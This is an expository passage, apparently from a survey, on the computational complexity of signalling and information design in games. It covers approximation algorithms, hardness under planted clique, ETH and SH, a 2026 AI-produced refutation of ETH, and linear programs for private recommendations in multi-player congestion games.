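In the cargo game, suppose Row settles and Column guards site 1 with probability g. With ε = 0, this is an equilibrium if 16m₁(1 − g) ≤ 3 and 16m₂g ≤ 3. For g = 1/4, this means m₁ ≤ 1/4 and m₂ ≤ 3/4, and for g = 1/2, m₁ and m₂ must each be at most 3/8. Each value of g gives a region with straight edges and one corner on the hyperbola, and together these regions fill the curved region. A list containing only g = 1/4 and g = 1/2 misses some beliefs between the two corners, such as (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). At this belief, Row could gain 0.6 by searching site 1 when g = 1/4, so g = 1/4 covers the belief if we allow an error of 0.6 out of 16.

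Signals can be merged here too. If two signals lead to the same strategies, those strategies are still an ε-equilibrium at the weighted average of the two beliefs, and the principal's payoff is the same weighted average of the two payoffs. One signal per strategy profile on the list is therefore enough. As with roads, a single linear program over the joint probabilities of states and signals can cover the whole list, so the algorithm never has to choose a collection of supports.

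For a fixed number of players, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and quasi-polynomial in the number of strategies. The principal's payoff is at most ε below that of the best scheme with exact equilibria, but the players are only in an ε-equilibrium. As the game with "stop" shows, the principal can gain a great deal from allowing ε-equilibria.

### Small samples of states

Beliefs are also lists of probabilities, so we can sample them in the same way. In *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling*, Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015) draw s states from a belief μ, allowing repeats, and replace μ with the belief that gives each draw weight 1/s. This random belief equals μ on average, so a principal can replace the signal that leads to μ with signals that lead to the sampled beliefs, and the beliefs still average to the prior.

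We therefore need to consider only beliefs that are averages of s states. With M states there are C(M + s − 1, s) such beliefs, which is polynomial in M when s is fixed. A linear program then chooses how often to use each one.

In the cargo game with two states, four draws give the beliefs 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, at which Row earns 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 respectively. For the prior 0.3, the program puts weight 0.4 on belief 0 and 0.6 on belief 1/2, which earns Row 3.6. The best possible payoff is 3.64, and sending no signal gives 3.36.

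Players respond to expected payoffs, which are averages. Averages over a sample of 100 states are usually close to averages over the full million, even though a belief over the sample is very different from an even belief over all the states.

### Two conditions on the principal's payoff

How large s must be depends on how errors in these averages affect the principal's payoff. Cheng and colleagues write this payoff as g(Aμ), where μ is the belief and each row of the table A lists one quantity, such as a payoff entry, across the states. Aμ contains the expected value of each quantity, and g turns these values into the payoff. All numbers lie between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues use the name "mixture selection" for the problem of finding a single belief that maximises g(Aμ), and they place two conditions on g.

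- The function is c-Lipschitz if changing every input by at most δ changes the output by at most cδ.
- The function is β-stable if random corruption does little harm on average. Some inputs may take arbitrary wrong values, possibly all at once, but each input is wrong with probability at most α. The expected output must then fall by at most αβ.

The proof needs both stability and the Lipschitz condition. With s = 2 ln(2/α)/δ² draws, each expected value is off by more than δ with probability at most α. Stability limits the loss from these large errors to αβ, and the Lipschitz condition limits the loss from the smaller ones to cδ. If β and c are constants, s does not depend on the size of the game, and the linear program gives a PTAS.

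An auction meets both conditions. Several bidders compete for an item whose exact type only the seller knows. After the seller publicly describes the item, each bidder bids its expected value to them, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Errors in the bids change this price by no more than the largest error, so the revenue is 1-Lipschitz. A corruption can lower the price only if it reaches one of the two highest bids, which happens with probability at most 2α, so the revenue is 2-stable. For an error of 0.1 in values between 0 and 1, the formula gives 3,506 draws, whatever the number of bidders or item types. The running time is polynomial, but with an exponent in the thousands.

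Neither condition is enough alone. A voting game on a network of n points, with one state and one voter per point, shows this for stability. Voter i gains 1/2 from a proposal in state i, loses 1 in the state of any linked point, and loses 1/(4n) in every other state. Voters say yes if their expected gain is at least zero, and g is the share who do. The function g is 1-stable, because corrupting one voter changes only one vote, but it is not Lipschitz, because a tiny change in belief can flip a vote. At least one of any two linked voters says no, because the one whose own state is less likely expects a loss. Spreading the belief evenly over a set of unlinked points wins all their votes. Finding the best belief therefore means finding the largest set of unlinked points, which is NP-hard even to approximate with an error of a small constant fraction of n.

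For a Lipschitz function that is not stable, the guarantee weakens to quasi-polynomial time. Any function of n inputs is still 2n-stable, because the chance that at least one input is wrong is at most nα and the output can fall by at most 2. We can compensate by making α about ε/n, and the number of draws then grows like (ln n)/ε². Cheng and colleagues give a Lipschitz function that has no PTAS under a standard conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random networks.

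Payoff tables fall into this weaker case or worse. With k players and n strategies each, the inputs are the (k + 1)n^k expected payoffs of the players and the principal. The principal's payoff in the best exact equilibrium is not Lipschitz, since a tiny change can destroy an equilibrium. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare it with the best ε-equilibrium among small samples of strategies, which survives small changes. This gives a scheme with the same double tolerance as in 2014, in time polynomial in

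M^(ln(n/ε)/ε²) and n^(ln n/ε²)

for a fixed number of players. The earlier method is faster when there are many states, since its running time is polynomial in M. The newer one also covers auctions and votes, and gives a stronger result for zero-sum games. If the principal wants to maximise one player's payoff there, the payoff is Lipschitz without any tolerance, so the players can be in exact equilibrium and only the beliefs need sampling.

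### A faster scheme for structured games

Bhaskar and colleagues remove the logarithm from the exponent for zero-sum games in which Row's payoff in state θ has the form

ā_ij + b_i^θ + d_j^θ.

The state adds one bonus that depends on Row's strategy and another that depends on Column's, while the interaction ā_ij is known. This resembles a road network with known slopes and uncertain offsets. When Row compares strategies, Column's bonus is the same for all of them and cancels, as Row's does when Column compares. The support conditions are therefore jointly linear in the belief and the strategies, so the belief regions have straight edges. But Row's payoff still contains the products x_i b_i^θ μ_θ and can be curved within a region, so the traffic program does not apply.

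Their method gives each state θ a weight w_θ and each belief μ the weighted sum Σ w_θ μ_θ. If no belief has a value above its weighted sum, the weighted sum of the prior is an upper bound on the value of any scheme, and the lowest such bound equals the value of the best scheme. An algorithm tests a set of weights by looking for the belief whose value exceeds its weighted sum by the most. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of these tests, each accurate to ε, produces a short list of beliefs from which a linear program builds a scheme within 5ε of the best. This step works for every zero-sum game.

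The test itself is easy under a Lipschitz condition on Column's bonuses, which requires that changing the probability of every state by at most δ changes each expected bonus Σ_θ μ_θ d_j^θ by at most γδ, for a constant γ. For example, suppose an attacker and a defender each choose a point in a network, and the state is also a point. The attacker earns 1 if the attacker's point is linked to the state, and loses ρ if the defender chose the attacker's point and another ρ if the defender chose the state. Each of the defender's bonuses depends on the probability of a single state, so the condition holds with γ = ρ.

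The algorithm tries every belief whose probabilities are multiples of ε/γ. To see why this is enough, take the best belief μ* and fix Row's equilibrium strategy there. We can write μ* as an average of grid beliefs that each differ from it by at most ε/γ in each state. Row's expected bonus minus the price is linear in the belief, so it is at least as high at one of these grid beliefs as at μ*. Column's bonuses change by at most γ × ε/γ = ε, so that grid belief is at most ε worse than μ*. For γ = 1, ε = 0.1 and M = 100 states, the grid has about 4.3 × 10¹³ beliefs, and this number grows like M¹⁰.

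These games do not have constant noise stability, so the two conditions of Cheng and colleagues are sufficient for a PTAS but not necessary. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that an FPTAS for this class would imply P = NP.

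## Zero-sum games: easy equilibria, hard signals

Dughmi studied signalling in zero-sum games because, as we saw, their equilibria are easy to compute and any hardness must come from choosing the beliefs. If both players hold the belief μ, a linear program finds Row's equilibrium payoff val(μ), which is the largest v for which some probabilities x_i satisfy

Σ_i x_i Σ_θ μ_θ a_ij^θ ≥ v for every column j.

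The principal in these games wants to maximize Row's payoff. Finding the best scheme for Column is the same problem with the players exchanged. By choosing at random between the best scheme for Row and the best scheme for Column, the principal can reach every average payoff in between, so an algorithm that maximizes Row's payoff can be used for other goals too.

### Attack and defence on a network

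Dughmi's hard examples are versions of the attacker-defender game from the end of the previous section. Row, the attacker, again earns 1 for naming a point linked to the state θ, and loses ρ if the defender guards θ and another ρ if the defender guards the named point. All n points are equally likely to be the state, and the defender may now guard up to d points.

With one guard (d = 1), the defender chooses the point that is most likely to matter. If μ_v is the probability that the state is v and x_v the probability that the attacker names v, the attacker's payoff is

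(chance of hitting a link) − ρ · max_v (μ_v + x_v).

Suppose the network has eight points in two groups of four, with links between all points of the same group and none between the groups. Let ρ = 1.

| The principal reveals | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1/8 |
| the state | 0 |
| the group that contains the state | 1/4 |
| the pair that contains the state, with each group divided into two pairs | 1/2 |

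If the principal reveals nothing, the attacker hits a link with probability 3/8 and loses 1/8 + 1/8 to the guard. If the principal reveals the state, the attacker always hits a link, but the defender always guards the state. If the principal reveals only the pair, the attacker picks each of the other two points of the group with equal probability. The attacker then always hits a link, and the defender catches each of the four points only half the time. No belief is worth more than 1/2 to the attacker, so revealing only the pair is best.

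A good signal must therefore narrow the state down to a set of points with many links, but not to so few points that the defender can cover them. In a large network, it can be very hard for the principal to find these large, densely linked sets.

### Hidden cliques

A clique is a set of points that are all linked to one another. Suppose we flip a coin for each pair of n points to decide whether to link them. With a million points, the largest clique in such a network almost certainly has fewer than 40 points. Now suppose we choose k points at random and add all the missing links among them. The planted clique problem is to find these k points, given only the finished network.

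Polynomial-time algorithms can do this if k is at least of order √n, which is 1,000 in the example. For smaller k, we can try every set of about 2 log₂ n points and check whether the points linked to the whole set form a large clique. This takes quasi-polynomial time, and a million points have about 10¹⁹² such sets. Dughmi's version of the planted clique assumption is that, for some k growing faster than log² n and more slowly than √n, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with constant positive probability.

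In a signalling problem, the principal must send good signals in most states, but a single planted clique would contain few of them, so Dughmi plants 3n/k cliques. With n = 1,000,000 and k = 600, there are 5,000 cliques, and only about 5 per cent of the states belong to none of them.

Finding a constant fraction of these cliques is no easier than finding the clique in a network with only one planted. Given such a network, we can plant the other 4,999 ourselves. The original clique is indistinguishable from the ones we added, so an algorithm that finds a constant fraction of all the cliques finds the original with constant probability. This is surprising, because it is trivial to detect that many cliques have been planted. In the example they add about 450 million links, while the number of links in a purely random network typically varies by about 350,000, so counting links shows that there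 are cliques, though not where they are.

### Reading the cliques off a good scheme

Dughmi chooses the penalty and the number of guards so that ρd = k/150. A principal who knows the cliques announces a clique that contains the state. The attacker picks a random point in it and almost always hits a link, while the defender can guard only a small part of the clique. The attacker therefore earns at least 0.8 on average.

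An algorithm cannot find a scheme much better than 1/2 without finding cliques. To prove this, Dughmi first shows that high-probability points do not help the attacker. At most ρd points have probability above 2/(ρd) in either the belief or the attack. A defender who guards d of them at random protects each with probability at least 1/ρ. Each time one of these points comes up, the attacker loses at least 1 on average, which is as much as the attacker earns from a link.

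Only the remaining probability counts, and it spreads over at least ρd/2 points, which is proportional to k. Between any two sets of this size, the coin flips alone link about half of the pairs, so a payoff above 1/2 + ε must come partly from planted links. For each signal, a linear program finds the ρd/2 points with the most links to the belief. For a constant fraction of the planted cliques, one of these sets contains a constant fraction of the clique's points.

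We can then recover the whole clique by drawing a random sample of a constant times log n vertices from the set and trying every subset of the sample. There are only polynomially many subsets, and one of them lies inside the clique and is large enough to identify it. The vertices adjacent to all of this subset are the members of the clique and a few others, which we can remove because they have too few edges to the rest.

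A polynomial-time algorithm for the best scheme would therefore contradict the planted clique assumption. The consequence for approximation depends on how we make ρd equal k/150. With one guard, the penalty ρ must be k/150, which grows with the network. After we rescale all payoffs to lie between −1 and 1, the gap between 0.8 and 1/2 shrinks to about 22/k. This rules out an FPTAS, which could reach an error that small in polynomial time, but not a PTAS.

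With ρ = 1, the gap stays constant, but the defender needs k/150 guards. For k = 600 and a million points, there are about 4 × 10²² ways to place the four guards. The equilibrium is still easy to compute, because the payoffs depend only on a million numbers, the probabilities that the defender guards each point. This version rules out a PTAS for games with a short description, but not for games given by full payoff tables.

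### From signalling schemes to single beliefs

Bhaskar and colleagues rule out an FPTAS under the weaker assumption that P ≠ NP. Their proof reverses an argument from the previous section, where we gave each state a weight w_θ and looked for beliefs with a value above their weighted sum. The best weights solve the linear program

minimise Σ_θ w_θ μ₀(θ), subject to Σ_θ w_θ μ_θ ≥ val(μ) for every belief μ,

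which is the dual of the signalling problem. Testing a set of weights means looking for a constraint that they violate, and Bhaskar and colleagues call this the dual signalling problem. According to a general theorem of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, a fast algorithm for optimising over a convex set gives one for finding violated constraints, and vice versa. We used an algorithm for the dual problem to find signals, but a hardness proof needs the opposite direction.

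It is enough to consider equal weights. If every weight is η, the weighted sum is η for every belief, so the test is whether some belief is worth more than η to Row. To decide this with a signalling algorithm, let opt(λ) be the value of the best scheme when the prior is λ. This function is concave, since a principal can split a mixture of two priors into its parts and use the best scheme for each. Its maximum equals the value of the best single belief. A scheme's value is an average over the beliefs its signals induce, so it cannot exceed the value of the best belief, and a principal whose prior is already the best belief can achieve that value by revealing nothing.

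In the cargo game of the previous section, with the cargo at one of two sites, opt rises in a straight line from 3 at m = 0, joins the curve 16m(1 − m) at m ≈ 0.433, and reaches its maximum of 4 at m = 1/2, which is also the best single belief. Maximising opt is easy because it is concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum. The ellipsoid method finds the maximum by repeatedly cutting away part of the space of priors, using the signalling algorithm to evaluate opt.

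The ellipsoid method can magnify errors in these evaluations by a factor polynomial in the number of states. To find a belief within ε of the best, the signalling algorithm must be accurate to ε divided by this factor. An FPTAS can achieve that in polynomial time, but a PTAS in general cannot, so the argument rules out an FPTAS but not a PTAS.

To show that the best belief is hard to find, we reuse the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network with links only between its left and right sides has r points on each side with all r² links between them. We then play the security game on this network with one guard and the tiny penalty ρ = 2rnε, where n is the number of points and ε = 1/(2n⁸).

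If the r points on each side exist, the uniform belief over the left points is worth at least 1 − 2nε, because the attacker can choose uniformly at random among the right points, always hit a link and lose only ρ/r = 2nε.

Conversely, suppose some belief is worth at least 1 − (2n + 2)ε. Then the attacker misses so rarely that every point with a belief of at least 1/n³ is linked to every point that the attacker names with probability at least 1/n³. These two sets must lie on opposite sides. The penalty is also at most (2n + 2)ε, so μ_v + x_v is at most (1 + 1/n)/r at every point. Each set therefore has more than r − 1 points, and hence at least r.

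The values in the two cases differ by 2ε, or about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for a network of 20 points. An FPTAS would still distinguish them in polynomial time, because 1/ε is 2n⁸. The result therefore concerns very precise answers and does not rule out a fast algorithm that is accurate to 1 per cent.

### Forcing beliefs to spread out

Ruling out a PTAS for games given by payoff tables requires a constant gap and bounded payoffs. The penalty ρ has to grow with the network, so it cannot meet both conditions. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore replace the guards with a device that Feder, Nazerzadeh and Saberi invented to eliminate equilibria with small supports.

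Row again names a point, and the state is again a point. One of Column's strategies gives Row a payoff of 1 if the two points are linked and 0 otherwise. Column also has a very long list of strategies that guard against Row concentrating on a few points. Each assigns every point a random number, −18 with probability 3/80 and 2 otherwise, and Row's payoff is the number of the point it named. A second list works the same way, except that Row's payoff is the number of the state.

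The average number is 2 − 20 × 3/80 = 1.25. If Row's choice and the belief are both spread evenly over many more than log n points, every strategy on the lists gives Row more than 1 on average, so Column prefers the strategy that rewards Row for links, which gives Row at most 1. But if Row puts more than a tenth of the probability on a set of at most c·log n points, the list is long enough to include a strategy with −18 at all of these points, which gives Row less than −18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.9 = 0. The same holds if the belief is this concentrated, so a scheme can be worth close to 1 only if the beliefs and Row's strategies all have supports of more than c·log n points.

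For five given points, a random strategy has −18 at all of them with probability about 7 in 100 million, so we expect to need more than 13 million strategies to find one. For sets of size c·log n, the required number is a power of n, so the table has polynomial size, but with the constants in the proof the exponent is in the hundreds of thousands.

Bhaskar and colleagues apply this game to a network with 5n/k planted cliques, which together cover more than 99 per cent of the points. Announcing the cliques gives Row at least 0.99, and an algorithm can recover a constant fraction of the cliques from any scheme that gives Row at least 0.97. Dividing all payoffs by 20, to bring them between −1 and 1, reduces the gap between 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.001. So under the planted clique assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within 0.001 of the best scheme.

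### Hiding a puzzle in the signals

The planted clique assumption concerns random networks, and we would prefer an assumption about worst cases. But P ≠ NP is probably too weak to rule out a PTAS. The algorithm of Cheng and colleagues gets within any constant error in quasi-polynomial time, so if this task were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm. Rubinstein's *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (2015) instead uses the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. In 3-SAT, the task is to set n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value.

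A 3-SAT formula can be converted, using the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, into a constraint satisfaction problem in which each constraint involves two variables, as in map colouring. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies every constraint, and if not, every assignment violates at least a constant fraction η of them. The new problem is larger than the formula by only a polylogarithmic factor.

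Rubinstein divides the n variables of the puzzle into about √n groups of at most 2√n variables, so that any two groups share at most a constant number of constraints. Row and Column each name a group and values for its variables. The state also consists of a group and values, both random. For a small constant δ, Row earns

- δ if Row's values are consistent with the state's values,
- minus δ² if Column's values are consistent with the state's values,
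- δ³ if Row's values and Column's values are consistent with each other.

A principal who knows a solution to the puzzle wants to tell the players about it, but the state's random values usually belong to no solution. Each player therefore also names a shift, a fixed change to all values, and the players' values count only if both name the same shift. For every state, some shift turns the state's values into part of the solution, and the principal announces that shift. To make the players use it, the game gives every shift a secret one-bit code and rewards a player who names the right code. The principal reveals the code only for the correct shift, so a player who named any other shift would have to guess its code.

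The signal also contains the solution, but no information about the state's group. The players then do best by choosing a group at random and naming its values in the solution. All three checks succeed, and Row earns δ − δ² + δ³.

If the puzzle has no solution, Column can imitate Row by choosing a random group and drawing values from the same distribution as Row. A side bet, in which each player tries to guess the other's group, forces Row to choose groups almost evenly. Column then agrees with the state nearly as often as Row does, so the first two terms are at most about δ − δ². Any assignment breaks a fraction η of the constraints, so Row and Column contradict each other with constant probability, and Row loses a constant fraction of δ³.

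A signal reaches the higher payoff only if it contains mutually consistent values for every group. Rubinstein uses this requirement to overcome the main obstacle. Each state describes only about √n variables, so a scheme might otherwise succeed by revealing small fragments that do not belong to any full solution.

The game has N = 2^(constant × √n) strategies per player, so n is proportional to (log N)². If the puzzle takes time 2ⁿ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, then approximate signalling takes time N^(log N), up to similar factors. This would match the running time of Cheng and colleagues' algorithm almost exactly.

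### Relative errors and lies

Rubinstein also shows that it is NP-hard to find a scheme worth at least 1 − ε times the best one, for some constant ε. In the proof, each group contains a single variable, which keeps the game polynomial in size. Two variables chosen at random share a constraint with probability only d/n, where d is the number of constraints per variable. Row's payoff is therefore tiny in both cases, but the ratio between the two payoffs is constant.

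Bhaskar and colleagues point out that this kind of relative hardness does not in general rule out an additive FPTAS. It does in Rubinstein's game, because the two payoffs differ by a constant divided by n, and an FPTAS could distinguish them in polynomial time.

Relative errors need careful interpretation when payoffs can be negative. Subtracting a constant from all payoffs can bring the best value close to zero, where even a tiny absolute error is a large relative one. Rubinstein's payoffs have both signs, but he shows that it is still hard to get within a small fraction of the total size of the positive and negative payments, so cancellation between the two does not explain the hardness.

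In the paper's harder case, both players still receive the same signal, but the principal lies about the signalling scheme. A mechanic might promise to report every fault in a used car and then always report that the car is excellent. The players interpret the signal according to the promised scheme. Rubinstein proves that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to find a pair of promised and actual schemes whose value is within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the best pair's value.

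The proof embeds a hard signalling game in an easy one. With probability 2⁻ⁿ, the players face the hard game with their roles reversed, and Column can also take a fixed payment instead of playing. Otherwise, Row earns 1 if Column plays and 0 if Column takes the payment. If the puzzle has a solution, the principal promises signals that make the hard game worth playing for Column, and then sends such a signal every time. Column always plays, and Row almost always earns 1. If the puzzle has no solution, no honest scheme makes the hard game worth playing for Column, so no promise can persuade Column to play. Column always takes the payment, and Row earns almost nothing.

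The result depends on players believing the principal completely. Rubinstein notes that they would eventually stop trusting the principal if the game were repeated many times.

### The refutation of ETH

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted ETH. Both gave algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

and even count the solutions. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI also published a proof for the checking program Lean, with a slightly weaker bound.

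Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. There are three switches and two rules: switch 1 or 2 must be on, and switch 2 or 3 must be on. Five of the eight settings satisfy both rules. To count them, we score each rule 1 if a setting satisfies it and 0 if not, multiply the two scores, and add up the products over all settings. If we replace switch 2 in the second rule with the blend (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, the sum becomes 5 − 2T.

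At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into two separate parts with 3 and 1 good settings, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. The sum is linear in T, so its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 give the count of 5 at T = 0. In general, the algorithm evaluates a polynomial at points where a large formula nearly splits into small parts, then uses those evaluations to reconstruct the polynomial's value at the point where the formula does not.

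Dias and Lima extract the constants from OpenAI's sharpest proof and find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the algorithm is guaranteed to be faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. But ETH concerns growth as n tends to infinity, so the size of the constants does not stop the algorithm from refuting it.

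Rubinstein's theorem that ETH rules out a PTAS remains valid, but ETH is false, so the theorem alone no longer implies anything about signalling. The new algorithm does not provide a faster way to find signals either, because the reduction turns formulas into games, not the reverse. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the consequences derived from ETH may still be true.

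### The same bound from a weaker assumption

In 1990, nine years before ETH, Stearns and Hunt proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Under SH, no algorithm can decide in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε > 0, whether a formula of length L with clauses of any length has a solution. The new algorithms are consistent with SH because they divide the exponent by only about √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

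Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, prove that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement for 3-SAT with n variables in place of L. They also show how to transfer lower bounds to other problems. If a reduction turns every 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus clauses) into an instance whose parameter p is at most s^(b+o(1)), then under SH no algorithm solves the new problem in time 2^(p^(1/b−ε)), even with an extra factor polynomial in the instance length.

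To apply the rule to signalling, let p = log N, where N is the size of Rubinstein's game. A strategy consists of a shift, a code, a group, a guess at half of the groups for the side bet, and values for the variables of one group. If each variable has q possible values, there are at most q^(2√n) shifts, at most q^(2√n) lists of values, about √n groups, and fewer than 2^(√n) ways to choose half of the groups. The product is 2 to the power of a constant times √n, so log N grows at most in proportion to √n.

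Rubinstein computes the codes for all shifts from 2q√n random bits in a way that keeps any two of them independent, which is enough for the proof. The number of states is then also 2 to the power of a constant times √n, whereas an independent code for each shift would give 2^(q^(2√n)) combinations of codes. Since the puzzle has at most s variables up to logarithmic factors, log N = s^(1/2+o(1)), and the rule applies with b = 1/2.

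Suppose an algorithm always got within Rubinstein's constant error in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)), which equals 2^((log N)^(2−ε)). Substituting log N = s^(1/2+o(1)) gives an algorithm for 3-SAT with running time

2^(s^(1−ε/2+o(1))),

which contradicts SH. SH therefore rules out time N^((log N)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0. This is slightly weaker than the old bound, but it still grows faster than any polynomial, so there is no PTAS if SH is true.

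Ruling out a PTAS requires a much weaker assumption than SH. For a fixed error, a PTAS runs in time N^C for some constant C, so with the reduction it would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(s^(1/2+o(1))). The new algorithms have a much larger exponent, s^(1−o(1)). Even if a 2^(s^0.9)-time algorithm for 3-SAT refuted SH, the reduction would still rule out a PTAS, as long as no algorithm ran in time close to 2^(√s).

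Replacing ETH with SH changes other bounds for games in the same way. Braverman, Ko and Weinstein used ETH to show that finding an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff takes time N^(log N), up to lower-order factors in the exponent. Bhaskar and colleagues used this result to derive a similar bound for finding the best single belief. Both bounds come from a reduction in which log N grows like the square root of the formula's size, so they become N^((log N)^(1−ε)) under SH. The next section makes the same replacement for public announcements to many players.

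Some bounds for other problems weaken more under SH. Enumeration solves the k × k clique problem, which asks for a clique with one point from each row of a k by k grid, in time 2^(O(k log k)). ETH implied that this is essentially optimal, but SH rules out only 2^(k^(1−ε)) and leaves open a 2^k-time algorithm. The weaker bound matters little for signalling, because Rubinstein's bound already held only up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

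The W[2]-hardness of finding equilibria with small supports never depended on ETH. It rules out fixed-parameter algorithms if FPT ≠ W[2], which follows from the standard assumption FPT ≠ W[1]. That standard assumption used to be derived from ETH, and Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, shows that FPT ≠ W[1] can replace ETH in many other lower bounds.

### Assumptions that remain open

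The NP-hardness results in this section assume only that P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question on 3 December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics and advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

The planted clique assumption also seems to be intact. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results from early October 2026, has 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles concerns planted cliques. The refutation of ETH does not directly affect the assumption, which is only that the planted clique problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. A quasi-polynomial one is already known.

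The evidence for the assumption is mainly that known methods fail. Jerrum showed that a natural random search does not find cliques much smaller than √n, Feige and Krauthgamer ruled out a family of convex relaxations, and Feldman and colleagues ruled out a broad class of statistical algorithms. These results don't rule out a new idea, and attempts to refute ETH had also failed for 27 years before October 2026.

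The planted clique assumption implies P ≠ NP, because checking whether a set of points is a clique is fast. But Bhaskar and colleagues noted in 2016 that no reduction was known between the planted clique assumption and ETH. If someone found a fast algorithm for planted cliques, the bound from SH would still hold. If SH failed, their argument would still rule out a PTAS under the planted clique assumption.

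## Many players: private recommendations and shared announcements

In the hard zero-sum games of the previous section, both players hear the same announcement. If the principal can send each player a separate message, there are no supports to choose, and a single linear program finds the best scheme. But this program grows exponentially with the number of players, so large games are easy to solve only if their structure allows a smaller program.

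### What separate messages add

Zhou, Nguyen and Xu give a two-player example in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games* (2021) and a version for any number of players in their poster *Algorithmic Information Design for Singleton Congestion Games*. Suppose drivers for a ride-hailing company must decide where to wait. One of two districts is good tonight, each with probability 1/2, and the company knows which. A driver in the good district loses nothing unless all the drivers go there, in which case each loses 1. A driver in the bad district loses 2. Drivers can also wait at a supermarket, where each always loses 1.2.

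| Scheme | Total loss, 2 drivers | Total loss, 20 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 2 | 20 |
| Reveal the good district | 2 | 20 |
| Best public scheme | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Best private scheme | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the company reveals the good district, everyone goes there and loses 1. The best public scheme leaves the drivers 80 per cent sure which district is good. All but one of them go there and lose 0.4 on average, while the last driver waits at the supermarket. This driver would lose 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 by joining the others, the same as by staying, so any more precise announcement would make the last driver join them.

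With private messages, the company can pick one driver at random, send that driver to the supermarket, and tell all the others which district is good. The chosen driver learns nothing about the districts and would lose 1.5 on average in either of them. The other drivers lose nothing, and no assignment of drivers has a lower total loss.

### One linear program

Every message in this scheme amounts to advice on where to go. By the revelation principle, the principal never needs any other kind of message. Given any private scheme and an equilibrium of the game that follows it, the principal can replace each message with a recommendation of the action the player would have taken after it. Several of the old messages may lead to the same recommendation. The recommended action was a best choice after each of them, so it is also a best choice for a player who knows only that one of them would have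 arrived.

Let π(a | θ) be the probability that the principal recommends the action profile a, which lists one action for each player, in state θ. Player i obeys the recommendation k if, for every other action l,

Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_{a with a_i = k} π(a | θ) · [u_i(a, θ) − u_i(a with l in place of k, θ)] ≥ 0,

where u_i is the player's payoff. These obedience conditions are linear in the unknowns π(a | θ), as is the principal's expected payoff. The only other requirements are that the probabilities are non-negative and add up to one in each state.

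No one has to guess a support, because the solution shows which actions the players use. If the principal never recommends an action, that action's conditions reduce to 0 ≥ 0. A private recommendation can depend on the state, so each product of a belief and a strategy can be a single unknown. These products prevented a linear program for public signals.

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) credits this linear program to the economists Bergemann and Morris, who call its solutions Bayes correlated equilibria. According to *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023), these are all the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium under some information structure, so an analyst can use the conditions to test whether observed behaviour fits a given game.

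The program has one variable for each state and action profile. With three actions per player and two states, its size is as follows.

| Players | Variables | Obedience conditions | Support profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 12 | 49 |
| 10 | 118,098 | 60 | 282,475,249 |
| 20 | 6,973,568,802 | 120 | about 8 × 10¹⁶ |

The size of the program, like the number of support profiles, is polynomial in the length of a full payoff table and exponential only relative to a shorter description of the game. Even then, an optimal scheme can be short, because a linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive variables than conditions. With 20 players there are 122 conditions, counting one equation per state. The difficulty is finding which variables, at most 122 of the seven billion, should be positive.

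*On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which players move in turn along a tree and receive advice for the whole game at the start. A player's list of complete plans can be exponentially long in the size of the tree, and so can the list of obedience conditions. The paper constructs small trees in which every optimal correlated equilibrium uses exponentially many plans. The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium when games are given as payoff tables, but in these tree games it is harder, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal.

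### Counting players instead of naming them

Zhou and colleagues study singleton congestion games, in which each of N players chooses one of R resources, such as a district. The allowed resources may differ between players. The cost of a resource never falls as more players use it, and can depend on the state in any way. The principal wants to minimise the total cost.

A player's cost depends only on the player's own resource and the number of players on each resource. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace π(a | θ) with the probability that, in state θ, player i goes to resource r and the numbers of players on the resources are n₁, …, n_R. Twenty players can be divided among three resources in 231 ways, so with two states the program has 2 × 231 × 20 × 3 = 27,720 variables instead of about seven billion.

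The principal still has to turn these probabilities into a recommendation for each player. The principal first draws the numbers n₁, …, n_R. For these numbers, the program gives each player a probability of going to each resource. These probabilities form a flow from players to resources, with one unit leaving each player and n_r units arriving at resource r. Since these totals are whole numbers, the flow is a weighted average of flows that send each player to exactly one resource, and the principal draws one of those according to the weights. The running time is polynomial in N^R, so it is polynomial in N when R is fixed.

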